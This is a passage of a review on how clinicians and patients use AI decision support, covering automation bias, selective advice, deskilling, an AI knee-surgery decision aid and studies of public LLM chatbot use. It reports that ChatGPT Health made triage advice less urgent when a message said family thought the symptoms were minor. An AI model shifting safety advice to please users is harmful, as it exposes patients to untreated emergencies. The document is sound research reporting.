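|---|---|---|
| **Clinician right** | 68% | 12% |
| **Clinician wrong** | 17% | 3% |

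A clinician who always follows the AI is right 85% of the time. Picking at random whenever the clinician and the AI disagree lowers this to 82.5%. Always picking the right answer when they disagree raises it to 97%, with errors only when both are wrong. The gain from having two opinions therefore depends entirely on knowing which to trust in each case.

Nobody reaches 97%, because that would require already knowing the answer. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) uses a fairer benchmark, the accuracy a person would reach by making the best use of the information in both judgements. Suppose the clinician feels sure about half of the scans and gets 95% of those right, but only 65% of the rest. If the AI gets 85% of each half right, the clinician does best by keeping their own answer when sure and following the AI when unsure. That gives 90% accuracy, compared with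 80% for the clinician alone and 85% for the AI alone.

Steyvers and Kumar, in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, call this complementarity. It is harder to achieve when the clinician and the AI make the same mistakes. If both were wrong about the same 10% of scans instead of 3%, always choosing the better of their two answers would give 90% accuracy instead of 97%. Steyvers and Kumar note that in many studies where AI helped people, the AI was more accurate than they were, so they could improve just by copying it.

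The fracture example assumes there is one right answer, which isn't always true when choosing a treatment. An AI could give the correct survival figures for throat cancer and still recommend the wrong operation for Nora, who knows the odds and would rather keep her voice. Her doctor should then rely on the figures and ignore the recommendation.

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) found that clinicians often adapted the AI's advice rather than simply accepting or rejecting it. When the advice was presented in some formats, this helped make up for its weaknesses. For example, a doctor who plans to give one litre of fluid might give one and a half after the AI recommends two. Recording only whether doctors followed the advice would misrepresent that decision.

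### Predicting how a clinician will respond

A system can model the clinician as well as the patient. The advisor in *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) estimates how likely a person is to accept a recommendation that contradicts their first answer, given the person's confidence and the AI's. It then compares the expected loss with and without the advice. If the advice would probably do harm, the advisor withholds it and defers to the person's own judgement.

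If the clinician is equally likely to accept good and bad advice, the expected gain from showing it in a disagreement is

gain = P(accept) × [P(AI right) − P(clinician right)]

Suppose the clinician in the fracture example accepts half of the advice that contradicts their own judgment. When the clinician is sure and the AI disagrees, showing the advice lowers the clinician's chance of a correct answer from 77% to 50%. When the clinician is unsure, the AI is right in 75% of disagreements, so showing the advice raises that chance from 25% to 50%. Always showing the advice gives 82.5% accuracy overall, while showing it only when the clinician is unsure gives 85% with the same AI and clinician.

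In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) tested this kind of selective advice in a large experiment. People made better decisions when the system advised them only where advice was likely to help than when it advised them every time. They also responded more positively to the advice they got.

Confidence seems to be a useful input for such a model. In an experiment outside medicine, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that people who were more confident in their first answer were less likely to adopt the AI's, with an odds ratio of 0.58. That ratio would lower a 50% chance of accepting the advice to 37%. According to Steyvers and Kumar, people also consider the AI's stated confidence and overall accuracy, and in one study their strategy was close to the best possible. People can judge an AI without learning the right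 answers by checking it against cases they feel sure about. In medicine this could mislead them, since an AI that does well on obvious fractures may still fail on subtle ones.

Expertise, or at least the belief that one has it, also affects how people use AI advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites evidence that experts trust decision support less and follow it less often. It investigates whether an AI that sometimes declines to answer would appeal more to people who consider themselves experts, and whether it would put off those who feel less competent and depend on steady guidance. If it did both, a hospital would need different settings for consultants and trainees.

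A clinician's past behaviour can tell a user model more than a job title alone. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) examined how radiologists used an AI that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The radiologists agreed with 97% of its negative results but only 84% of its positive ones. Female radiologists were 6 percentage points less likely than male radiologists to overrule a positive result. Individual radiologists also differed widely, so a model based on the average radiologist would mispredict many of them.

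Predicting that a clinician will accept advice doesn't show whether they should. In the formula, P(accept) only multiplies the difference in accuracy, so a developer who raised it everywhere would also make harmful advice more harmful. When a system gives advice selectively, the absence of advice is also ambiguous. A radiologist who sees no mark on a scan may conclude that the AI found nothing, when it found something but predicted that the radiologist would handle it better alone. The system would have to display these two cases differently.

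In *Human-Clinical AI Agent Collaboration*, Kadem and Al-Khazraji propose a system that would monitor physical signals from the clinician, such as pupil size, to detect mental overload or inattention. It could then ask the clinician to think harder, pause, bring in another person, or stop giving help itself. Nobody has tested the proposal. Calling a colleague seems safer than withdrawing the AI's help, because a tired doctor may need a warning most.

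### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Automation bias can lead a clinician to act on a machine's false alarm, or to miss something because the machine raised no alarm. Experiments usually test for this bias by planting errors in the advice.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on LLMs, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations if they wished. For half of the doctors, the researchers inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. About 70% of each group consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

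Doctors given error-free AI advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points. But the trial had no group without AI, so some of the gap may reflect a lack of helpful advice rather than harm from the errors. It also had no doctors without the training, so it can't show whether the training reduced the problem.

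Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) addressed the first of these difficulties in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In some, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses. In the others, it ran without showing the doctor its output. When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if they had seen it and 38.8% of the time if they hadn't. Because doctors often made the same mistake without seeing the AI's suggestion, counting every match as automation bias would greatly exaggerate that bias. The 17-point difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

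The assistant also helped doctors reach the correct diagnosis, which was among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without it. Consultations with the assistant took 10.7% longer. The comparison somewhat favors the AI because the unassisted doctors could not look anything up. The company that makes the assistant also took part in the research.

The largest effects of AI advice come from breast imaging. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a rating of how suspicious it looked. The radiologists believed the ratings came from a new AI. The researchers made the first ten ratings correct to build trust, then made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

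| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience gave only partial protection. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a smaller study of brain scans with nine readers and 20 cases, found a sharper difference between inexperienced and experienced readers. When the AI falsely marked a bulging artery, the share of ratings that called the scan unremarkable fell from 63.3% to 23.3% among inexperienced readers but did not change among the most experienced.

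AI advice may be more dangerous when it misses a disease than when it raises a false alarm. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a 2026 study in which ten readers examined 60 mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%, and eye tracking showed that they looked at those images slightly less. On healthy cases that the AI wrongly flagged, they correctly cleared 39% with the AI, up from 21% without it. The AI scored each area it marked, and low scores may have reassured readers. On one normal mammogram whose marks scored 35% or less, six readers saw something suspicious without the AI and two did with it.

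Clinicians may not notice when AI advice misleads them. *Automation complacency* (Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 crossover study in which misleading advice contributed to nearly half of the errors clinicians made with AI, yet all of those interviewed denied that it had misled them. The problem isn't specific to AI. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

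The AI in these experiments is wrong far more often than a good product would be. A better estimate of AI's overall effect weighs the harm from bad advice against the benefit from good advice. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports both for people reading X-rays. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same with an AI that was right 85% of the time, the net gain would be 10.7 points. Students lost more from wrong advice (9.6 points), and their accuracy on images that showed disease fell by 3.4 points overall.

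Doctors in ordinary practice may also copy AI advice less than the experiments suggest. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real clinics, where a classifier could barely distinguish notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes by doctors who didn't. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it would not reveal a doctor who occasionally adopted a bad suggestion, and the result would look the same if doctors had ignored the good suggestions.

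### Good advice that goes unused

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo et al., 2024) reports a trial in which 50 US doctors worked through complex cases using their usual reference sources. Some of them, chosen at random, could also use GPT-4. Their median score was 76%, against 74% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors who had GPT-4 would probably have done much better by pasting in each case and copying the answer than they did by using the model as an assistant.

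Goh and colleagues suggest that doctors wrote poor prompts, stuck to their first impressions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them. The trial didn't test any of these explanations. It was also small, with six cases and an old model, but under-use loses more accuracy with newer models. If the AI in the fracture example were right 95% of the time, it would be right and the clinician wrong on 19% of scans, and the reverse would be true on only 4%. Choosing at random when they disagreed would then give 87.5% accuracy, well below the AI alone.

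Doctors make much better use of AI when they screen for cancer. The Swedish MASAI trial, which Sánchez reviews, randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read with AI support or by the standard two readings. AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%. Screening can find more cancers and still miss dangerous ones, so the researchers also counted cancers that appeared before the next screening. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, which shows that AI support was at least not meaningfully worse. The trial did not measure deaths or the detection of harmless cancers.

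Sánchez thinks the difference between these trials may come from how easily a doctor can check the advice. A radiologist can look at a marked spot in seconds, while checking a fluent diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. No trial has tested this directly, but it fits five studies of 731 people summarised in *AI Watchdog* (2026), where explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI took less effort than solving the problem. Explanations that are hard to check can make people more willing to accept wrong answers.

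People may also give up on an AI after seeing it fail. Steyvers and Kumar describe experiments in which participants who had watched an algorithm make mistakes preferred human judgement, even though the algorithm was more accurate on average. Those participants chose only once and never learned how their choice turned out. In later studies, people who made many such decisions became more selective. Clinicians might therefore learn to use a system better if someone regularly told them when they had been right to overrule it.

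In the pulmonary embolism study, radiologists rejected 30% of the clots that the AI reported in the first year, a higher share than over the whole period. They may have learned to trust a good system or become less careful with a bad one, and agreement rates alone don't show which. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* cites research in which experienced radiologists who dismissed AI advice were more likely to reach a wrong diagnosis.

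Sometimes ignoring the AI is sensible. Hundreds of US hospitals installed a commercial model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. A doctor who had learned to disregard the model was treating it more appropriately than the hospital that relied on it. But individual doctors see one alert at a time and can't easily work out how often the model is wrong. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) argues that doctors rely on AI both too much and too little because they lack warning signs of when it is unreliable. A radiologist can tell when a patient has breathed during an MRI scan and spoiled the image, but an AI often gives no comparable sign that it can't handle a case.

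### Asking clinicians to think first

Designers can use "cognitive forcing functions" to try to interrupt clinicians' automatic agreement with AI advice. A system might hide its advice until the clinician has entered a diagnosis, or require the clinician to give a reason the advice could be wrong. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to safety practices in aviation and medicine, such as checklists and the "diagnostic time-out". It summarizes earlier research as showing that these functions reduce over-reliance, but people often find the most effective ones frustrating or cumbersome.

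*Who Goes First?* (2022) tested a simple way to reduce overreliance on AI among veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Some saw the AI's findings immediately, while others had to record their own first. Those who recorded their own findings first agreed with the AI less often when it was wrong, as intended, but also when it was right. They rated the AI as less useful and, when they disagreed with it, were less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. Overall diagnostic performance was slightly better in the group that saw the AI's findings immediately. Recording findings first did not lengthen the task.

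In the fracture example, a clinician who agrees with the AI less often can make worse decisions. Suppose the clinician accepts 80% of AI advice that contradicts their own judgement, whether the advice is good or bad, and is right 84% of the time. If a prompt cuts acceptance of both kinds to 50%, accuracy falls to 82.5%. If the prompt cuts acceptance of bad advice to 50% but of good advice only to 75%, accuracy rises to 86.8%. Over-reliance falls in both cases, so a trial that reports only that fall can't show whether decisions got better or worse.

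Prompts can also fail completely. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and three forcing prompts did not reduce the bias caused by AI recommendations. The prompts worked especially poorly for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, presumably the people the designers most wanted to reach.

More demanding methods take longer. Bernstein, who has researched radiologists' legal liability when they use AI, told AJMC (2026) that one possible safeguard is for radiologists to read each image twice, first alone and then with AI. A hospital that did this for every mammogram could lose much of the 44% saving in workload that MASAI found. The 2023 study cited by Janhonen and colleagues instead suppressed some of the AI's output, and its researchers reported fewer errors. Goh's doctors may have clung to their own first answers, and a prompt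 that makes every clinician commit early could worsen that problem. It seems more sensible to prompt clinicians only when they are unsure or a mistake would be serious, and then give them a reason they can check.

### Loss of skill

Clinicians who use AI every day may become worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI that points out possible adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done there without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

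The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The drop was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

The study was observational, so something other than AI could have caused the drop. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the season or workload may have changed. After AI was introduced, doctors used it in some colonoscopies but not others, and The ASCO Post reports that the allocation was random. The detection rate with AI was 25.3%, which adds to the doubt about the cause because it was lower than the same centres' rate before AI. In two randomised trials reviewed by Sánchez, AI had raised detection by about 9 and 14 percentage points. Either the Polish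 doctors had got worse at the whole task, with and without AI, or the later patients had fewer adenomas.

Other measures barely changed. According to The Hospitalist, patients with at least one adenoma had an average of 1.91 before the introduction of AI and 1.92 after it. Advanced adenomas, which are more worrying, averaged 0.062 per colonoscopy before and 0.063 after. This is mildly reassuring, but those averages are based on only about 50 advanced adenomas before and 40 after, too few to rule out a modest decline.

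Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may still have been able to recognise an adenoma. They may have got used to a machine that marks suspicious spots and searched less actively when it was off. That habit might disappear after a week of practice, whereas a loss of skill would take longer to repair. Three months of data aren't enough to tell which happened, and Sánchez found no other study that directly measured clinicians' unaided performance after routine use of AI.

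Yuichi Mori, one of the study's researchers, suggested that colonoscopies without AI in earlier trials may have differed from ordinary ones, Healthcare in Europe reports. If the doctors in the comparison group had already grown used to AI, they would have found fewer adenomas than usual, and the trials would have overstated AI's benefit.

Trainees, by contrast, may never acquire the skill. Buijsman and colleagues describe students who gave better feedback on one another's work with an AI tool, then did significantly worse once the tool was removed. Medical trainees may be especially vulnerable, because the least experienced readers were the most easily misled in the studies of mammograms and brain scans. A trainee who learns to read scans with the answer already marked could remain inexperienced and easily misled for longer.

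Not every lost skill matters, since a doctor who always has a reliable tool may not need to do its job by hand. Buijsman and colleagues compare some losses to what calculators did to mental arithmetic. But clinicians are supposed to catch the AI's mistakes, so they need to be able to do the task themselves. In a shared decision, the same skill lets a doctor tell a patient why the AI's estimate might not apply to her. Ordinary monitoring could miss a decline in this skill, because in the fracture example a clinician who always follows the AI scores 85% whether their own accuracy is 80% or has slipped to 60%. Sánchez proposes checking clinicians' unaided performance and tracking how often they overrule the AI, though nobody has shown that either measure protects patients.

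## What happened when patients used AI decision support

Patients have less to check an AI's advice against than clinicians do, but they can also use older decision aids, which set out the options and their outcomes and help patients work out what matters to them. These aids can be leaflets or videos with no AI, so an AI tool has to do better than they do to justify its cost and risks.

### Decision aids without AI

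*Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024) is the latest review of these aids by Cochrane, an organisation that pools the results of health research. It covers 209 randomised trials, in which 107,698 people faced 71 different decisions. People who used an aid scored 11.9 points higher out of 100 on knowledge than people who had usual care. They were also almost twice as likely to judge the risks accurately and 28% less likely to leave the decision to the clinician. Consultations took no longer if patients used the aid beforehand, but 1.5 minutes longer if they used it with the clinician.

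People with an aid were also 1.75 times as likely to make an informed choice that fitted their values, the result closest to the aim of shared decision-making. If 30 in 100 patients made such a choice with usual care, about 53 would with an aid. The review rates the certainty of this evidence as moderate and of the evidence on knowledge as high. The aids made no difference to how much people regretted their decisions.

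The size of the benefit depends on what the comparison group gets. In *Effectiveness of a patient decision aid for women considering post-mastectomy breast reconstruction*, women with and without the aid felt about equally well informed, scoring 18 and 19 on a scale where lower is better. In two earlier trials of online aids for the same decision, women who used the aid knew more than women given a good leaflet, but felt no less conflicted about the decision.

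### The knee-replacement trial

Jayakumar, Rathouz and colleagues (2025), in *Shared decision making using digital twins in knee osteoarthritis care*, tested an AI decision aid with patients who had advanced knee arthritis. Knee replacement helps many people, but about 20% get no worthwhile improvement. Alternatives include physiotherapy, exercise and weight loss.

All the patients first read about arthritis and its treatments. Some of them, chosen at random, then answered questions about their preferences, and a machine-learning model predicted how a knee replacement would turn out for them. These patients and their surgeons looked at a personal report of the results before they discussed what to do.

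| Outcome | Full AI aid (101 patients) | Education only (100 patients) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the decision process (0–100) | 84.4 | 71.4 | Yes |
| Conflict about the decision (lower is better) | 1.0 | 3.3 | Yes |
| Treatment matched the patient's stated preference | 91% | 76% | Yes |
| Regret at 3 months (0–100) | 22.4 | 25.9 | No |
| Regret at 6–9 months | 18.2 | 27.2 | Yes |
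| Knee health at 3 months (0–100) | 51.4 | 48.3 | No |
| Knee health at 6–9 months | 69.5 | 47.0 | Yes |
| Shared decision-making score | 25.6 | 25.0 | No |
| Had a knee replacement | 24.8% | 15.0% | No |
| Length of consultation | 24.0 min | 22.5 min | No |

The trial was too small to show whether the aid affects surgery rates. It could neither confirm nor rule out a rise from 15% to 25%, which would matter a great deal to patients and hospitals.

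The trial also cannot show how much of the benefit came from AI. The comparison group had neither the preference questions nor the predictions, and decision aids without AI also help people clarify their preferences. The same questions on paper might have produced much of the improvement. Separating the effect of the questions from that of the predictions would take four groups: education alone, education with the questions, education with the predictions, and education with both.

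The main result depends on how patients said the surgeon behaved. The process score comes from five questions about whether the surgeon offered a choice, discussed the pros and cons and asked what the patient preferred. The surgeons knew which patients had the full aid and may have talked to them differently. One of the two lead surgeons had helped develop the tool but had no personal financial interest in it. The shared decision-making score asks about similar things and hardly differed between the groups, perhaps because 68% of patients with the full aid and 59% of the others gave the highest possible rating.

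### An improvement that is hard to explain

The difference in knee health is surprisingly large. The group with the full aid ended up 22 points ahead on average, and the researchers count a gain of more than 20 points as a substantial benefit for a patient. Extra operations can't account for this. The surgery rates differed by about 10 percentage points, so each additional operation would have had to improve a knee by more than 200 points on a 100-point scale. Within the full-aid group, patients also had very similar results with or without surgery.

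Jayakumar and colleagues suggest that the aid made patients more engaged, gave them more realistic expectations and helped them keep to their treatment plans. That could explain part of the difference, but patients also rated their own knees knowing which group they were in. Patients in the full-aid group were also more likely to hold an advanced degree (28%, compared with 14% of the others). An earlier, smaller trial of the same tool found better knee health at three months, but this one did not. Another clinic would need to repeat the result before anyone could rely on it.

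The lower regret may have the same cause. Regret and knee health both differed clearly at six to nine months, but neither did at three months. People whose knees feel better have less to regret, however they made the decision. Ordinary decision aids don't reduce regret, so the knee result would be an important advance if the AI had caused it. But Jayakumar and colleagues also describe another team's two trials of a decision aid combined with a report of each patient's likely outcomes. In the first, patients made better decisions, mostly because they knew more. The second found no clear benefit for regret, satisfaction or quality of life.

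### A model of the knee more than the person

The researchers call their predictions a "digital twin", a virtual copy of the patient that software updates with new data. Its developers trained the model on data from more than 700,000 people who had had a knee replacement. The twin mostly represents the patient's body, using facts such as age, weight, smoking, other illnesses, X-ray results and recent hospital visits, but it also uses patients' ratings of their knee function and mental health. Given one patient who benefited from surgery and one who did not, the model ranks the one who benefited higher 77% of the time. No peer-reviewed paper describes how the developers built and tested it.

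Only three questions concern what the patient wants from treatment: how much lasting pain relief she hopes for, whether she is ready to take time off to recover, and how much surgical risk she accepts. She answers each on a scale from surgery to no surgery. Three more questions ask whether she feels informed, knows what matters most to her and can make the right decision. Her answers appear in the report beside the prediction but don't change it.

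A patient who wants lasting relief but fears surgery would therefore get two conflicting answers, and the tool would not help her decide which matters more. A discrete choice experiment would at least measure how much risk she would accept for a given amount of relief. The tool also predicts results only for surgery, so she sees her personal chance of improving with an operation next to general information about physiotherapy. This could make surgery seem better understood than it is, or make its risks more vivid.

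The trial took place in one university clinic, where surgeons already favoured shared decision-making and patients could get physiotherapy, weight management and psychological support in the same building. The aid might do more good in an ordinary surgical centre, because patients there hear less about the alternatives to surgery, but it might also do less good, because those alternatives are harder to get.

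### The public and the chatbot

The knee patients had a surgeon to explain their reports, but many people ask a chatbot before they see a clinician. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested how well that works in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They recruited 1,298 UK adults between August and October 2024 and gave each up to two of ten written scenarios, such as a persistent headache. Participants had to choose one of five actions, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions that might be responsible. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

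The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three LLMs or any source they would normally use at home. Most people who chose their own source used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. The table shows how the LLMs did when the researchers gave them the full scenarios, and how often a relevant condition came up when participants consulted the LLMs.

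| LLM | Right action, working alone | Relevant condition, working alone | Relevant condition came up in conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 48.8% | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 55.5% | 90.8% | 73.2% |

People who used the LLMs named a relevant condition in under 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in under 44.2%. People without an LLM did no worse at choosing an action, and their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. In Goh's trial with doctors, the LLM also did better alone than the people who consulted it.

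Some conversations went wrong at the start, when people described the problem. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with a message that left out important information. The person mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, and so got narrow answers. The LLMs also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

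People also failed to use correct suggestions from the LLMs. A relevant condition came up in at least 65% of conversations, but about half or more of the people who saw one left it out of their final answer. The LLMs suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions people named in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, which is little better than picking from the suggestions at random. One participant explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

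The participants weren't ill. Someone in real pain might describe it more carefully, but would also have to notice the important symptoms without a written scenario to consult. The study's questions also had correct answers, so it didn't test whether an LLM can help someone choose between options according to her values.

### Simulated patients are easier to help

Bean and colleagues repeated the experiment with an LLM playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real participants. Their scores were a poor guide to which scenarios real people would find hard, since the two groups' scores were unrelated for naming conditions and only weakly related for choosing an action. Simulated patients tended to get a scenario right every time or wrong every time, whereas real people's results varied.

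Much of the research on user models, including the work of Zhu and colleagues and of Cheng and colleagues, relies on simulated users and may miss these failures. A simulated patient who reports every symptom when asked, or accepts every good suggestion, does not reproduce the points where real conversations failed. Medical exam questions are no better as a substitute for testing with real users. In several cases, an LLM correctly answered more than 80% of the exam questions about a condition, but fewer than 20% of the people using it handled the matching scenario correctly.

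### Newer models

All three LLMs in that study are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions. In one early test, *ChatGPT Health*, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies (Ramaswamy and colleagues, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*). It recognised strokes, but advised some people with a dangerous complication of diabetes to see a doctor within a day or two instead of going to hospital. In borderline cases, its advice often became less urgent if the message said that family or friends thought the symptoms were minor.

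Part of the failure may come from the test's format. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested five leading models on messages written the way patients write. The models were 6.4 percentage points more accurate than under the original rules and recommended hospital for the diabetes patients every time. Forcing a model to answer with one of four letters caused some of the mistakes.

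Neither test involved real users. Rewriting a scenario in a patient's words while keeping all the information tests whether a model understands ordinary language, but not what happens when a frightened patient forgets to mention a symptom such as vomiting. That kind of omission is closer to what went wrong in the study by Bean and colleagues.

In Google's *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), a chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients at a primary care clinic. According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), doctors watched every conversation and never had to stop one on the safety grounds set in advance, though they corrected or added to as many as six. The study was small and had no comparison group, so it can't show that patients made better decisions, but it does support a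 larger trial. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment*, summarises more encouraging work by Cotte and colleagues, in which people who used an AI symptom checker became less uncertain and used health services more appropriately.

### Helping people ask

An AI could ask patients for information they leave out. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) compared a chatbot that answered first with one that asked clarifying questions for four turns before answering. All ten participants answered the second chatbot's questions, and eight preferred it. The delay could have annoyed people, so this preference is useful to know, but it doesn't show that the answers were better. Many participants also wanted to know how to manage a condition, which early chatbot versions explained only after more prompting.

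Another solution is to teach patients how to use the AI. *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 2,113 people in 11 Chinese provinces. Everyone consulted a chatbot based on GPT-4o mini, and half first had lessons, with videos of 30 seconds or less on topics such as how to begin. Evaluators then read the conversations and scored how well people understood their own health needs. The average score was 2.95 with the lessons and 2.34 without. People aged 40 and over gained twice as much as younger people.

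The lessons changed how people used the chatbot, but even the higher score is below the developers' target of 3.5 out of 5 in earlier testing. People who took the lessons also had longer conversations, which gave evaluators more text in which to find evidence of understanding. The trial had no group receiving ordinary care, so it can't show whether the chatbot itself helped.

Both approaches address the losses that occur when patients describe the problem. They do less about those that occur when someone is given three possible explanations and picks the wrong one. A system with a user model could check which explanation the user chose and why, but none of these studies tested that.

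### Too little use or too much

*Bounded Rationality in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making*, a theoretical preprint with no patient data, argues that people with cognitive biases will underuse AI health assistants. It predicts that biased patients respond weakly to differences in risk, so the cost of getting care largely determines whether they seek it.

An invented example shows how this could happen. One patient has a 2% chance of a serious illness, and another has a 30% chance. Either would lose 1,000 points if the illness went untreated, so their expected losses are 20 and 300 points. If the burden of seeing a doctor, in money and trouble, is 50 points, only the second patient should go, and the same is true if it is 200. But suppose the chances feel like 10% and 15%, so that the expected losses feel like 100 and 150 points. Both patients then go when the burden is 50 points, and neither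 goes when it is 200. An assistant that gives them the correct figures will change little if the chances still feel like 10% and 15%.

A survey of 297 people, reported in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Yun and Bickmore, 2025), gives the prediction some support. Of the 63 who had used LLM chatbots for health information, 48% had followed the advice, a lower share than for search engines, health websites, forums or social media. The survey did not measure whether the advice was good, so it does not show whether ignoring it was a mistake. Only 19% of the chatbot users had checked the information elsewhere, which was also lower than for the other sources.

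Other evidence points towards too much trust. Dullabh, Zott and colleagues, in *Integrating Generative AI Into Patient-Centered Clinical Decision Support*, cite early findings that patients may take an LLM's confident tone as a sign of accuracy. Too little trust and too much could exist at once, as they do among clinicians. It remains unclear how people act on AI advice, because much of the research measures their intentions. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* describes experiments in which people said they would be less likely to follow a chatbot's advice than a doctor's, but most of this work did not observe whether they followed it.

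The biases in the preprint also differ from the failures that Bean and colleagues observed. Bean and colleagues required participants to consult the LLM at least once, so reluctance to use one can't explain the results. Persuading more patients to use AI assistants would not have helped those who had already asked one and then chosen the wrong suggestion.

### An aid for young people with arthritis

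Juvenile idiopathic arthritis begins before age 16, and doctors often have to try several drugs before one works. *An LLM-based decision aid for collaborative decision-making in juvenile idiopathic arthritis* (Barbaric, Benseler and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that uses a patient's history and a questionnaire about preferences to suggest treatments in plain language. The tool runs on OpenAI's o3 model. Three specialists rated its output for ten past cases.

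Of the outputs, 97% were rated at least acceptable for safety and for acknowledging what the patient had said. Fewer were rated at least acceptable for appropriateness of treatment (70%) and factual consistency (60%). In three of the five cases with the worst ratings, the tool recommended methotrexate to someone who had already taken it. Methotrexate had worked for these patients in combination with other drugs, but the tool attributed the benefit to methotrexate alone.

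The three specialists also wrote their own recommendations, and the tool agreed with each of them in one case out of ten. The specialists rarely agreed with one another either; one pair never agreed, and the other two pairs agreed once each. The tool matched the treatment that patients had received in two cases, while the specialists matched it in one, one and three. When several treatments are reasonable, disagreement with a doctor is poor evidence of error. Such disagreement is also a reason to ask patients what they prefer, because the medical facts alone don't determine the choice.

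The researchers also interviewed and surveyed 34 patients. Patients valued the questionnaire because it made them think about what they wanted and could remind them of symptoms they might forget to mention. Some said they rarely asked questions for fear of seeming to doubt the doctor, and expected the tool to make asking easier. Patients were less sure that it would help them choose a medicine, and 52% answered "maybe". One worried that it would give patients a "false sense of superior knowledge" and cause friction. Several thought the tool's value depended entirely on whether the doctor was willing to look at it.

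These were mostly predictions about how the tool would help. Acknowledging a preference is also easier than acting on it. If an output notes that a girl hates injections and then recommends a weekly injection, it has acknowledged her preference, but the rating wouldn't show whether the recommendation took it into account.

### Four weeks with an LLM

In *More than Decision Support*, Cao, Ji and colleagues (2026) asked 25 patients with various conditions to keep diaries for four weeks about how they used LLMs, and then interviewed them. Patients used LLMs to prepare for appointments, to understand medical terms afterwards, to negotiate treatment decisions with their clinicians, and for comfort. One patient with a perforated eardrum consulted an LLM at several stages, for different purposes each time.

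Cao and colleagues conclude that this use changes how patients see their own role and how much they trust and defer to clinicians. A trial that measured one decision would miss most of this change. A patient who learns over several weeks what her test results mean may take a larger part in a later choice, even if she never discussed that choice with the LLM. An early misunderstanding could likewise influence everything that follows.

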